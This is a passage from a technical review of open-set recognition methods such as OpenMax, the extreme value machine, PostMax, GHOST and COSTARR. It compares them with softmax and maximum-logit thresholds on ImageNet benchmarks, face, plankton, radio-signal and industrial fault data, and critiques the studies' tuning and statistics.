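OpenMax has one clear success: rejecting non-animals with a dog classifier at low FPRs. On the P1 unknown classes, it had the highest CCR at 1% FPR with all three losses, including the garbage-class loss (55.5%, against 48.0% for the maximum logit). At 0.1% FPR, its CCR was about 14 to 16 percentage points higher than that of the better threshold for each loss. At 10% FPR, the maximum logit had a higher CCR than OpenMax, although only by 0.2 points on the EOS network.

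On P2, OpenMax did much worse than the maximum logit with the softmax loss and about the same with EOS. With the garbage-class loss, it did better at 1% FPR (20.5% against 16.1%) and slightly worse at 10%. Tuning on negative classes can also fail to improve results on unknown classes. With the softmax loss, OpenMax had a slightly higher CCR than the softmax threshold on the negative classes at 1% FPR, but a lower one on the unknown classes.

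On P3, where known and unknown classes are of the same kinds, OpenMax and the softmax threshold differed by at most 0.6 points at 10% FPR with every loss. This difference is about one standard error for 7,550 known test images, and Bisgin and colleagues trained only one network per combination. They conclude that no method gives a reasonable improvement over the softmax threshold when the classes are this similar.

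With the EOS loss, at least one of the two thresholds beat OpenMax on the negative classes in all three protocols at both FPRs, even though the search used other images of the same classes, which ought to favour OpenMax. The Weibull step seems to add nothing on these classes once the network has been trained on them.

At 10% FPR on unknown classes, the EVM beat the maximum logit on only two of the nine networks, by 1.3 and 0.5 points. It also had the best CCR of any method on P2 at 0.1% FPR (11.3%, with the garbage-class loss), but that figure depends on about three unknown images.

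Bisgin and colleagues, much like Vignotto and Engelke, suggest that the EVM is weak because distances between known classes may be a poor guide to where unknown classes lie. That does not explain why the EVM did so much worse than the softmax threshold on P1 after EOS training, with a CCR of 3.1% against 40.8% at 1% FPR. A likely reason is that EOS gives unfamiliar images short feature vectors, and the EVM's cosine distance ignores length. OpenMax also used cosine distance here, but it applies the result to the logits, which still depend on length.

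The maximum logit had a higher AUROC than OpenMax on the unknown classes for all nine networks. Bisgin and colleagues strongly discourage using AUROC because it ignores labels and can hide what happens at low FPRs. For example, on the softmax-loss network for P1, the maximum logit has an AUROC of 0.969 and OpenMax 0.920, but OpenMax is the better choice for anyone who can tolerate only 1% false acceptances.

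OpenMax changed few correct labels to wrong ones. With no rejection, its accuracy on known classes ranged from 2.1 points below that of the network alone to 1.1 points above it.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain OpenMax's losses to other methods in this study, because the search covered more settings for OpenMax than for any other method and maximized the same kind of measure as the final test. Still, the rule for breaking ties may have selected some inferior models, and a search that included unstretched distances and Euclidean distance might have found better ones.

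### OpenMax in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark on which OpenMax had scored below the maximum logit for small images. The new version includes ImageNet, uses three training runs instead of one for the smaller data sets, and keeps the validation classes separate from the test classes. The table gives AUROCs for unknown images that resemble the known classes.

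| Known classes | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.748 |

OpenMax scored below the softmax threshold on all four datasets and above the maximum logit only on CIFAR-10, by 0.001. It did better on unknown images that look very different from the known classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, it scored 0.893 on those images, compared with 0.852 for the softmax threshold, but the maximum logit scored 0.896 without any Weibull fit. This agrees with P1, where the unknown classes were also easy to detect and both OpenMax and the maximum logit improved on the softmax threshold.

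In the earlier version of OpenOOD, OpenMax was 56.1% accurate on the CIFAR-100 classes, 21 points below softmax. In the new table, its accuracy is 77.25%, the same as that of every other method that leaves the network unchanged. Either a fault in the earlier set-up lowered its accuracy, or the new figure is the network's accuracy before OpenMax revises the logits.

The benchmark can tune a method's settings by searching for the values with the highest AUROC on separate validation images from known and unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues do not list the OpenMax values beside their results, so the tuning is harder to judge than in Bisgin and colleagues' study. Tail size could partly explain OpenMax's deficit of 0.04 to 0.05 on CIFAR-100. But any search would have tuned OpenMax on unknown images, which neither threshold needs.

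The ranking was similar on medical images. In one set of results from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, the average AUROC on the images least like the training data was 0.659 for OpenMax, 0.809 for the softmax threshold and 0.830 for the maximum logit. On images closer to the training data, all three scored between 0.52 and 0.57, little better than chance.

### Testing the maximum logit itself

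To serve as the baseline to beat, the maximum logit also needs testing on hard unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark for this purpose. For classifiers of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, they took 2,000 other classes from the full ImageNet database and split them into "easy" and "hard" halves by their distance from the known classes in the hierarchy. Three smaller data sets cover bird species, car models and aircraft types, with difficulty based on how similar the classes are in labelled features such as bill shape.

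The benchmark comparison compared the maximum logit with ARPL, a method that trains the network with learned points representing what each class is not. It therefore does not test OpenMax, but it does show how a threshold performs against a more elaborate method.

| AUROC, easy / hard | ARPL | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.793 / 0.740 | 0.787 / 0.728 |
| Birds | 0.835 / 0.755 | 0.883 / 0.793 |
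| Aircraft | 0.870 / 0.777 | 0.907 / 0.823 |

ARPL was slightly better than the maximum logit on ImageNet, but the maximum logit was clearly better on birds and aircraft. The maximum logit also usually has a small advantage over the softmax threshold, although the order reversed in Bisgin and colleagues' P3 results. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared the two under several training methods. In two of its sets of results, switching from the softmax threshold to the maximum logit raised the average over four open-set benchmarks from 0.913 to 0.924 and from 0.934 to 0.937.

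The network can matter more than either choice. Among ResNets of different sizes, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.99 between accuracy on the known ImageNet classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. Across very different network designs, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones.

The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones also mattered much more than their number. Switching from the easy to the hard half of the ImageNet classes lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06 for both methods, while increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. The openness formula, which Rudd and colleagues used to set the EVM's threshold, depends only on the number of classes.

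## PostMax and its successors on large pretrained networks

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) presents PostMax, which was designed for large networks that other groups had already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. PostMax corrects the maximum logit score for feature length and adds an extreme value fit. The maximum logit score had beaten OpenMax in most of the large comparisons. Terrance Boult, one of the four researchers, also co-developed OpenMax.

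### A generalized Pareto fit without a tail

PostMax has one calibration step and one test step:

1. For every training image that the network classifies correctly, divide the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, $\ell(x) = \max_j z_j / \lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$. Fit a single GPD to all these values.
2. For a new input, compute $\ell$ and look up the fitted distribution function $\Psi(\ell)$. Reject the input if the result is below a threshold.

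The label stays the same, because dividing all the logits by one number doesn't change which is largest.

Cruz and colleagues justify the GPD with the theorem about values above a high threshold. But the threshold they suggest is the smallest score of any correctly classified training image, so the "tail" contains every score they collected from 1.28 million training images. They present not having to choose a tail size as an advantage over earlier methods, and for the user it is. But the theorem doesn't cover such a fit, because it describes excesses only as the threshold approaches the top of the range. A GPD also has no peak in the middle, but the scores of a whole training set usually cluster around a typical value. The theorem also describes only the highest scores, although rejection depends on the lowest.

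Cruz and colleagues call $\Psi(\ell)$ the probability that an input is known, but even with a perfect fit, it would be below 0.5 for half of the correctly classified training images.

### What the division contributes

PostMax passes every input through the same GPD curve, so any AUROC gain over the maximum logit score must come from the division. The table shows results for Hiera-H, a large vision transformer.

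| Unknown images | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| NINCO | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Textures | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

These gains are large, but they are smaller against the softmax threshold, which beats the maximum logit on all five sets with this network.

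A logit is the product of the feature length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between the two vectors, plus a constant $b_j$. Dividing by the feature length gives

$$\frac{z_j}{\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert} = \lVert w_j\rVert \cos\theta_j + \frac{b_j}{\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert}.$$

Apart from the constant, PostMax is a threshold on the angle between an input's features and the weights of its predicted class. The accepted region is therefore unbounded, as it is for OpenMax with cosine distance.

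Cruz and colleagues chose this correction after finding that unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones. They illustrated this with 20 images of a single ImageNet class and 20 images from each of five unknown sets that a transformer had wrongly put in that class. The average feature length was 3.48 for the known images and 5.26 to 5.92 for the unknown sets. After division by feature length, the average score was 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown sets. Multiplying average length by average score gives raw logits of about 9.2 for the known images and 8.2 to 10.0 for the unknown sets, so the two groups would be almost impossible to separate by logit alone.

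In their paper's supplementary material, Cruz and colleagues measured the length of the feature vector in three ways and found that the choice made no difference in a test on Textures. They also varied the network, the validation data and the relative weight of known and unknown images, but they did not remove the GPD in any of these experiments.

### Operational open-set accuracy

A real system needs a threshold before it meets its unknown inputs. Cruz and colleagues object that AUROC averages over all thresholds without recommending one, and that papers often tune thresholds on the test set. Their alternative measure starts from a weighted accuracy,

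$$\mathrm{OSA}(\theta) = w\,\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $w$ the weight of the known inputs. A system that correctly labels and accepts 70% of known inputs and rejects 90% of unknown ones scores 0.80 with $w = 0.5$. To get the operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), one finds the threshold with the highest OSA on validation data and applies it unchanged to the test. The validation data contain known images and "surrogate" unknown images, which stand in for the unknown classes of the test.

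The GPD does not help the threshold carry over to new data. The procedure picks the threshold from the scores observed in validation. If it picks 1.9 for the plain ratio $\ell$, it picks $\Psi(1.9)$ for PostMax, and both rules accept the same test images, ties aside. Rejecting a fixed share of known inputs, such as 5%, does not require a fitted curve either when there are over a million training scores.

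The main experiment used 9,800 images from the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as surrogates. On Hiera-H, PostMax scored 0.864 on OpenImages-O, compared with 0.814 for the softmax threshold. On NINCO, PostMax scored 0.740 and the softmax threshold scored 0.739, although PostMax's AUROC was 0.04 higher.

A method that ranks inputs better can still score lower because of where its threshold is set. Cruz and colleagues also set the threshold using the benchmark's easy half and tested on its hard half. On Hiera-H, the softmax threshold then scored 0.673 and PostMax scored 0.634, even though PostMax had the higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.73). The same reversal occurred on ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network.

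OOSA also depends heavily on the mix of test images. In most experiments, $w$ was the share of known images in the test set. With 10,000 known images and the 50,000 unknown images in the easy half, a system that rejected everything would score 0.833. PostMax scored 0.818 on Hiera-H, and every other method scored lower.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does not use OOSA because the surrogates often come from a different data set, so the threshold has little relation to the boundary between the known and unknown classes at hand. *COSTARR*, a later paper from Boult's group, cites evidence that over 40% of the benchmark's ImageNet splits overlap with the known classes, and uses OpenImages-O for the surrogates instead.

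### GHOST

In *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers gave up extreme value theory. They explain that methods based on it are sensitive to outliers and mislabelled images, need extensive tuning, and reduce thousands of features to a single distance. An outlier does carry more weight in a 20-value tail than in an average, but it can still affect GHOST. Among 1,224 training values, one that lies 20 standard deviations from the mean raises the estimated standard deviation by about 15%.

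GHOST stores the mean $\mu_{j,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{j,d}$ of every feature $d$ for every class $j$, using correctly classified training images. For a new input with predicted class $j$, it adds up the standardized deviations and divides the logit by the sum:

$$s = \sum_d \frac{|\Phi_d(x) - \mu_{j,d}|}{\sigma_{j,d}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{z_j}{s}.$$

Suppose a class has two features with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. An input that deviates from the mean by 0.5 in only the first feature has $s = 5$, and one that deviates by 0.5 in only the second has $s = 0.5$. Both are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but dividing a logit of 10 by $s$ gives them scores of 2 and 20. GHOST has no tail size, distance measure or other setting to tune.

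Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that a threshold on $\gamma$ satisfies Bendale and Boult's open-set theory because the score falls as the distance from the mean grows. The score does fall this way when the logit is fixed and positive, but if the features keep growing in one direction, the logit and $s$ grow in proportion and $\gamma$ approaches a constant. If that constant is above the threshold, GHOST accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the class.

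The published comparison includes the softmax threshold and the maximum logit, but not PostMax. But both papers used ConvNeXtV2-H, and their AUROCs for these two baselines agree to two decimals, so one can compare their results.

| Unknown images | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
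| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

GHOST and PostMax are about equally good here, and both clearly beat the two thresholds.

GHOST scales each class differently, whereas PostMax uses a single curve, so GHOST can change how inputs from different classes rank against each other. A plain threshold rejects inputs from difficult classes first, which makes the CCR uneven across classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the CCR over the classes by its mean. With OpenImages-O as unknown images and an FPR of 10%, the ratio was 0.17 for GHOST, 0.38 for the softmax threshold and 0.52 for the maximum logit.

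They also tested whether the features follow normal distributions, with one test for each feature and class. For the transformer MAE-H, 2.79% of the 1.28 million tests, or about 35,700, rejected normality. If every feature were normal, there would most likely have been no rejections, because they used Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of even one false rejection below 5%. They were therefore wrong to regard 2.79% as what one would expect at 95% confidence. Passing such a strict test also doesn't show that a feature is normal. GHOST may not need normality, since one can standardize any feature by its mean and standard deviation. It did perform poorly on DenseNet-121, where 8.27% of the tests rejected normality, but that network was also the least accurate of the four they tested.

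### COSTARR and the verdict on OpenMax

*COSTARR* starts from the observation that a feature barely affects a class's logit when its weight for that class is close to zero. For example, a feature that responds to wheels might have almost no weight in the cat logit. A picture with a furry texture and wheels could then get a high cat logit, even though pictures of cats rarely activate the wheel feature.

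The method therefore concatenates two vectors, the features and their elementwise product with the weights of the predicted class. It computes the cosine between this combined vector and its average over the class's training images, then rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1. The score is the rescaled cosine multiplied by the top logit, also rescaled to that range, and uses no extreme value distribution. For example, a cosine of 0.8 rescales to 0.9, so with a rescaled logit of 0.5 the score is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

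The table shows the OOSA on NINCO, whose creators checked each image for objects from the known classes.

| Network | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

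COSTARR also performed best on the three other unknown sets in the main comparison. PostMax usually came second, but with ResNet-50 it did worse than both thresholds on NINCO.

An ablation in the same paper includes a baseline missing from the first OpenMax tests. This variant drops the logit and the weights, assigns each input to the class mean with the highest cosine similarity, and thresholds that similarity. It matched or beat PostMax on the area under the curve of CCR against FPR in all 12 combinations of three networks and four unknown sets. The paper's full method improved on the variant by at most 0.027, and by less than 0.01 on the two newer networks. Class means are evidently useful on these networks without a Weibull fit.

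*COSTARR* concludes that OpenMax and the extreme value machine were interesting but did not do much better than a good ordinary classifier. Two of its four authors are Boult and Walter Scheirer, who between them worked on meta-recognition, OpenMax and the extreme value machine. The paper cites results from Vaze and colleagues, which only weakly support this conclusion, as an earlier section explained. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz and colleagues made a similar statement and cited more direct evidence, the 2024 ImageNet evaluation by Bisgin and colleagues. Cruz and colleagues had left both methods out of the PostMax experiments, calling them "much worse" without giving figures.

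### Are unknown inputs longer or shorter?

PostMax is based on the finding that unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones, but Vaze and colleagues saw the opposite on CIFAR-10. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. A network with 1,000 classes has many features, and an unfamiliar image can weakly activate enough of them to produce a long vector and a high logit. This is less likely with ten classes. Cruz and colleagues recommend first checking the vector lengths in each network, and multiplying by the length instead of dividing if unknown inputs have shorter vectors.

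*COSTARR* rejects both rules because some classes have shorter features than the unknown inputs and others have longer ones. A correction should therefore depend on the class. In this view, PostMax works because feature length happens to carry some of the information missing from the logit.

Two papers from 2026 measured feature lengths on other networks. Bahavan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 50 to 100 types of birds, aircraft or cars, using four training methods that arrange the features by direction. Before they added their own modification, feature length alone separated known from unknown images with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.85, and known images had longer features in every case. Dividing by the length, as PostMax does, made almost no difference on average, although it should do harm when known images have longer features. Across the 24 combinations of training method and unknown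 set, PostMax's AUROC was higher than the maximum logit's in 13, lower in 10 and equal in one, with an average gain of about 0.001. It was lower for all four training methods on the hard aircraft set, by up to 0.028.

van den Bergh and colleagues also found shorter features for unknown images, on ResNet-50s that they trained from scratch on the three ImageNet protocols P1 to P3, which have 30 to 151 known classes. These results fit the explanation by number of classes, and neither paper tested networks with 1,000 classes, so they don't refute the original finding. The results for ResNet-50 point the same way. With 1,000 classes, *COSTARR* reports that PostMax improved on the maximum logit by 0.06 to 0.11 on three of four unknown sets, measured by the area under the curve of CCR against FPR. With at most 151 classes, van den Bergh and colleagues found a gain of at most 0.01 on the same measure.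 But the unknown images were different too, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

### Five methods on the same networks

The study by van den Bergh and colleagues is the most direct comparison of OpenMax with its successors, since it applies all of them to the same networks. They tuned OpenMax on validation data, trying 140 combinations of tail size, distance multiplier and $\alpha$, while the other four methods had nothing to tune. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained only on known classes. The CIFAR networks had four known classes, and their results are averaged over five runs.

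| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.953 | 0.801 | 0.864 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| Maximum logit | 0.985 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.966 | 0.945 |
| OpenMax | 0.987 | 0.834 | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| PostMax | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| GHOST | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

OpenMax did well only on P1, where the known classes are dogs and the unknown ones are not animals. On P3, it did no better than the softmax threshold. GHOST beat OpenMax on all three ImageNet protocols without tuning, but improved on the maximum logit by only 0.006 to 0.011. On the small CIFAR benchmarks, the maximum logit beat every other method.

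The PostMax in this comparison differs slightly from the original because van den Bergh and colleagues divided by the feature length plus 1 to avoid problems with very short features. This brings back some of the dependence on length that the division removes. For the same angle, and ignoring the constant, a feature vector of length 1 gets half the score it would get without the added 1, while one of length 10 loses 9%. Short features now count as slightly less familiar, which should help on networks where unknown inputs produce short features.

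The order changes again at low false positive rates. With the cut-off set to accept 1% of unknown images, GHOST had a CCR of 71.4% on P1, compared with 65.9% for PostMax and 65.0% for OpenMax. On P2, PostMax and GHOST were almost equal at about 30%, and OpenMax had 24.5%. On P3, the softmax threshold was best at 21.4%, followed by OpenMax at 20.9%. Each ImageNet figure comes from one trained network, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence that one method is better.

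Training on negative classes can make the length correction harmful. Objectosphere, one of the losses that van den Bergh and colleagues tested, pushes the features of negative images towards zero length. When the negative classes resemble the known ones, as on P3, it also shortens the features of known classes. They call this "magnitude collapse", and no later scoring step can repair it. With this loss, PostMax's AUROC on P3 was 0.863, below the softmax threshold's 0.878. Giving the negative images their own output avoided the problem, and PostMax then reached 0.895, the highest AUROC of any combination on P3. On the same network, OpenMax reached 0.870 and the maximum logit reached 0.885.

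## Tests on faces, plankton and radio signals

On ImageNet, OpenMax did best when the unknown images looked nothing like the known classes, for example when a dog classifier had to reject non-animals. In applications, unknown inputs often resemble the known classes. A stranger's face looks much like the faces of enrolled people, an unfamiliar plankton species looks like its relatives, and two radio transmitters of the same model differ only in small manufacturing flaws. If the ImageNet results carry over, fitting a Weibull distribution should help little in these cases.

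### Strangers seen in training and strangers never seen

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) compared the extreme value machine (EVM) with two simpler methods. Two of the four researchers, Rudd and Boult, had also developed the EVM.

The face test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs, divided by the number of images per person. The 602 people with more than three images were the known classes, and the system enrolled three images of each. The 1,070 people with two or three images were negative classes. The system was trained on one image of each and had to reject their other images. The 4,096 people with a single image were unknown classes. At an airport, the three groups would be wanted criminals, staff who pass the camera every day, and passengers.

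All three methods used the same 4,096 features from a face-recognition network. The baseline applied a threshold to the cosine similarity between a new face and the enrolled ones. The second method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), first projected the features so that images of the same person moved closer together and images of different people moved apart. It treated all the negative classes as one extra person. For each enrolled face, the EVM fitted a curve to the distances between that face and other people's training images, including the negatives.

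The original EVM halves these distances before the fit. Günther and colleagues instead multiplied them by an adjustable factor $a$. Suppose a fit to the full distances has a scale of 0.8 and a shape of 10. A new face at distance 0.5 then gets a membership probability below 0.0001 if $a = 0.5$ and 0.72 if $a = 0.7$.

The multiplier affects the ranking of faces much less. It multiplies every $-\ln\Psi$ by $a^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the curve's shape parameter, so the order can change only if $\kappa$ differs between curves or rounding creates ties. Large multipliers did create ties by giving many strangers a probability of 1.

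Günther and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.7 and a tail size of 500, about 17% of the distances available for each enrolled face. They tuned both values on the test images, including those of strangers, whereas the similarity threshold required no such tuning. They found that other values made surprisingly little difference.

When the strangers came from the negative classes, the similarity threshold did poorly at low false alarm rates, while LDA and the EVM did about equally well. When they came from the unknown classes, LDA did much worse at low false alarm rates but still beat the EVM at higher ones. The EVM beat the similarity threshold at almost every rate. The EVM identified about 60% of the enrolled people when it raised a false alarm for 1% of strangers. Günther and colleagues point out that, at that rate, an airport camera filming 100 people a minute would raise one false alarm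 a minute and miss 40% of the criminals.

This is a gain over a plain threshold on the same features. But the EVM also used the 1,070 negative images and gave each enrolled face its own scale, and neither of these advantages depends on extreme value theory. Günther and colleagues suggest that distances are distributed differently for different people and that both LDA and the EVM even out these differences. Z-norm, an older method, does something similar with only a mean and a standard deviation, but they left a comparison with it for future work.

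*Open-Set Face Identification on Few-Shot Gallery by Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that later face studies also tried OpenMax and PROSER on fixed features. Its own method instead retrains the network that produces the features.

### Plankton from the Baltic Sea

Automatic plankton cameras also photograph bubbles, fish eggs and species missing from the classifier's training data. Kareinen and colleagues tested OpenMax on 24,123 images of zooplankton in 20 classes and 63,074 images of phytoplankton in 50 classes, all from the Baltic Sea. For zooplankton, they trained on 12 classes, held out 3 as unknown and always treated the five rarest as unknown. For phytoplankton, they trained on 40 classes and held out 10. They rotated the held-out classes over five experiments.

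OpenMax used a tail size of 20 and revised the scores of the top five classes. The other two methods changed how the network learns and then used a plain threshold. ArcFace trains the network to separate classes by angle, and the system compares each new image with 100 stored images per class. Class Anchor Clustering (CAC), from Miller and colleagues, trains the network to place each class near a fixed centre and applies the threshold to a score based on the distances to the centres. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 with one threshold for all classes.

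| Images | Method | Known, correct without rejection | Known, accepted and correct | Unknown, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton | OpenMax | 97.2% | 94.6% | 64.8% |
| Zooplankton | ArcFace | 98.7% | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| Zooplankton | CAC | 99.4% | 96.1% | 75.9% |
| Phytoplankton | OpenMax | 97.0% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Phytoplankton | ArcFace | 98.2% | 93.2% | 73.7% |
| Phytoplankton | CAC | 98.6% | 95.0% | 72.9% |

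OpenMax rejected the fewest unknown images in both the zooplankton and phytoplankton collections, but rejection rates varied widely depending on which classes were held out. The standard deviation was 18 to 19 percentage points for zooplankton and 7 to 10 for phytoplankton.

Kareinen and colleagues say the task is difficult because related species differ only subtly, but they give no specific reason for OpenMax's lower scores. Part of the gap may come from the networks, since the one used with OpenMax was already less accurate before any rejection. The experiments didn't include a softmax threshold or maximum logit score on that same network, so they don't show whether the Weibull step helped or hurt.

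The Weibull fit is also questionable for the rare classes. Kareinen and colleagues balanced the training set by adding slightly distorted copies to small classes until each had 1,000 images. The smallest phytoplankton class has 19 images, about 11 of them for training, so each training image would have had about 90 versions. The 20 largest distances in such a class could all come from one or two original photographs and so be far from independent.

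Kareinen and colleagues used examples of the unknown classes to tune all three methods. They chose each threshold by the F-measure, averaged over the five experiments, on validation images that included the held-out classes. For OpenMax, the F-measure had no clear peak as the threshold changed, probably because its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, so the tail size already determines most rejections.

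They also tried a separate threshold for each class, set at a fixed quantile of that class's scores. This raised OpenMax's rejection rate on zooplankton to 71.2% but lowered it on phytoplankton to 67.1%.

### Drones and the claim of no manual threshold

In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used OpenMax to recognize drones and their controllers from their radio signals. They used 20 known classes, including one for background noise, and 5 unknown classes.

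Gao and colleagues' method builds on G-OpenMax, which retrains the whole network with artificial "unknown" examples. They found that this retraining changes the features so much that the artificial signals form their own cluster, away from the real unknown drones. They therefore froze the features and retrained only the classification layer.

| Version | Known signals, correct | Unknown signals, rejected |
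|---|---|---|
| OpenMax without artificial signals | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| G-OpenMax | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Retraining only the classification layer | 95.1% | 96.1% |

The percentages imply 1,250 unknown test signals, so the gain over plain OpenMax is 28 signals. Removing stretches of signal that contained only background noise helped far more, raising the rejection rate of Gao and colleagues' method from 65.0% to 96.1%. All three versions in the table include the Weibull step, and Gao and colleagues didn't compare them with a softmax threshold or maximum logit score, so we can't tell from this study what that step added.

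The only setting Gao and colleagues tune in OpenMax is the tail size. They present the method as free of a manually fixed confidence threshold, but by their own account the tail size trades accuracy on known drones against accuracy on unknown ones, much as a threshold does. They tried several tail sizes on validation data and kept the one that best balanced the two. Measuring that balance requires some kind of unknown example, but they do not say whether they used real drones or artificial signals. They also do not report the tail size they chose.

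### Other radio tests with a plain threshold

In *C²T-OpenMax*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison between OpenMax and a softmax threshold. They measured overall accuracy on 15 known and 4 unknown WiFi devices in eight groups of locations. The softmax threshold averaged 77.6% and the original OpenMax 77.2%. OpenMax did better in three groups, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

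The researchers fitted the Weibull distribution to the largest 5% of each class's distances. They say they chose the rejection threshold by accuracy on known devices, and they used no unknown devices to set it. Rejecting more inputs can only lower that accuracy, so they must also have had some target, which they don't state.

Their own version of OpenMax leaves out of the fit every training example that the network classifies correctly but with a probability of 0.8 or less. In a test with 12 known and 7 unknown devices, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.975. Training the network to form tighter classes instead raised it to 0.953, and both changes together gave 0.991. The dropped examples probably lie far from the class mean, so without them the curve starts closer to the mean and fewer inputs tie at a score of zero. But dropping them also moves the class mean, and might help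 a plain distance threshold just as much.

*Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* reports a much larger advantage for OpenMax. The experiment compared OpenMax with a single cut-off on the same distance measure, using six transmitters of the same type.

| Unknown transmitters | Best single cut-off | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 81.3% | 94.2% |
| 2 of 6 | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| 3 of 6 | 64.2% | 93.4% |

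The cut-off was the best of a range tried on the test data, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain why it did worse than OpenMax. But it was the same for all transmitters, whereas OpenMax had a curve for each and also used the network's activations. A separate cut-off for each transmitter might have closed much of the gap. The details of the fit seem to matter little, since raising the tail size from 10 to 60 left the rejection rate unchanged and lowered accuracy on known transmitters by only 0.85 points. The choice of distance mattered much more. With three unknown transmitters, OpenMax rejected 44% of their signals using cosine distance, 89% using Euclidean distance and 93% using both combined.

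In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a plain threshold on LoRa, a radio standard for connected devices. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct its own features, and rejected devices whose reconstruction error exceeded the threshold. In most cases this detected unknown devices better than OpenMax, nearest neighbours or a logit threshold. The method needs extra training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

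### Unknown faults in industrial plants

In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) classified the condition of industrial plants from sensor data. A plant runs in several modes, so examples of the same fault can form separate clusters, and they modelled each cluster separately. They measured Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for a cluster's spread in each direction, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each cluster.

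Their system finds the input's nearest cluster within the predicted class and rejects the input if the Weibull probability for that cluster exceeds a threshold. Since the system uses only one curve for each input, this is equivalent to setting a separate distance cut-off for each cluster.

The table gives average accuracy over known conditions and unknown faults. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of the training data. It does not use an extreme value fit.

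| Data | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | OpenMax | ViM | Weibull per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | 82.9% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 98.0% |
| Simulated tank reactor | 57.7% | 52.7% | 70.7% | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| Real test facility | 22.8% | 22.9% | 47.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

OpenMax was about 10 points worse than the softmax threshold on the chemical plant data, but 13 and 25 points better on the other two data sets. On the chemical plant data, every method wrongly rejected between 1% and 2% of known examples on average, so the cut-offs were about equally strict. Li and colleagues used the unknown faults only for testing. They do not report the tail size or the threshold.

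They ran an ablation on the chemical plant, changing one component at a time. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.9% with a single cluster per class, to 92.1% without the part of the network that emphasizes important moments in the signal, and to 92.9% without the training loss that tightens the clusters. None of the six variants replaced the Weibull with a simpler cut-off, such as the distance that contains 99% of a cluster's training examples. Even the variant with one cluster per class was 17 points more accurate than OpenMax. Both fit a Weibull to the largest distances from a class mean, so the difference must come from the features, the distance measure or how the system uses the fitted value.
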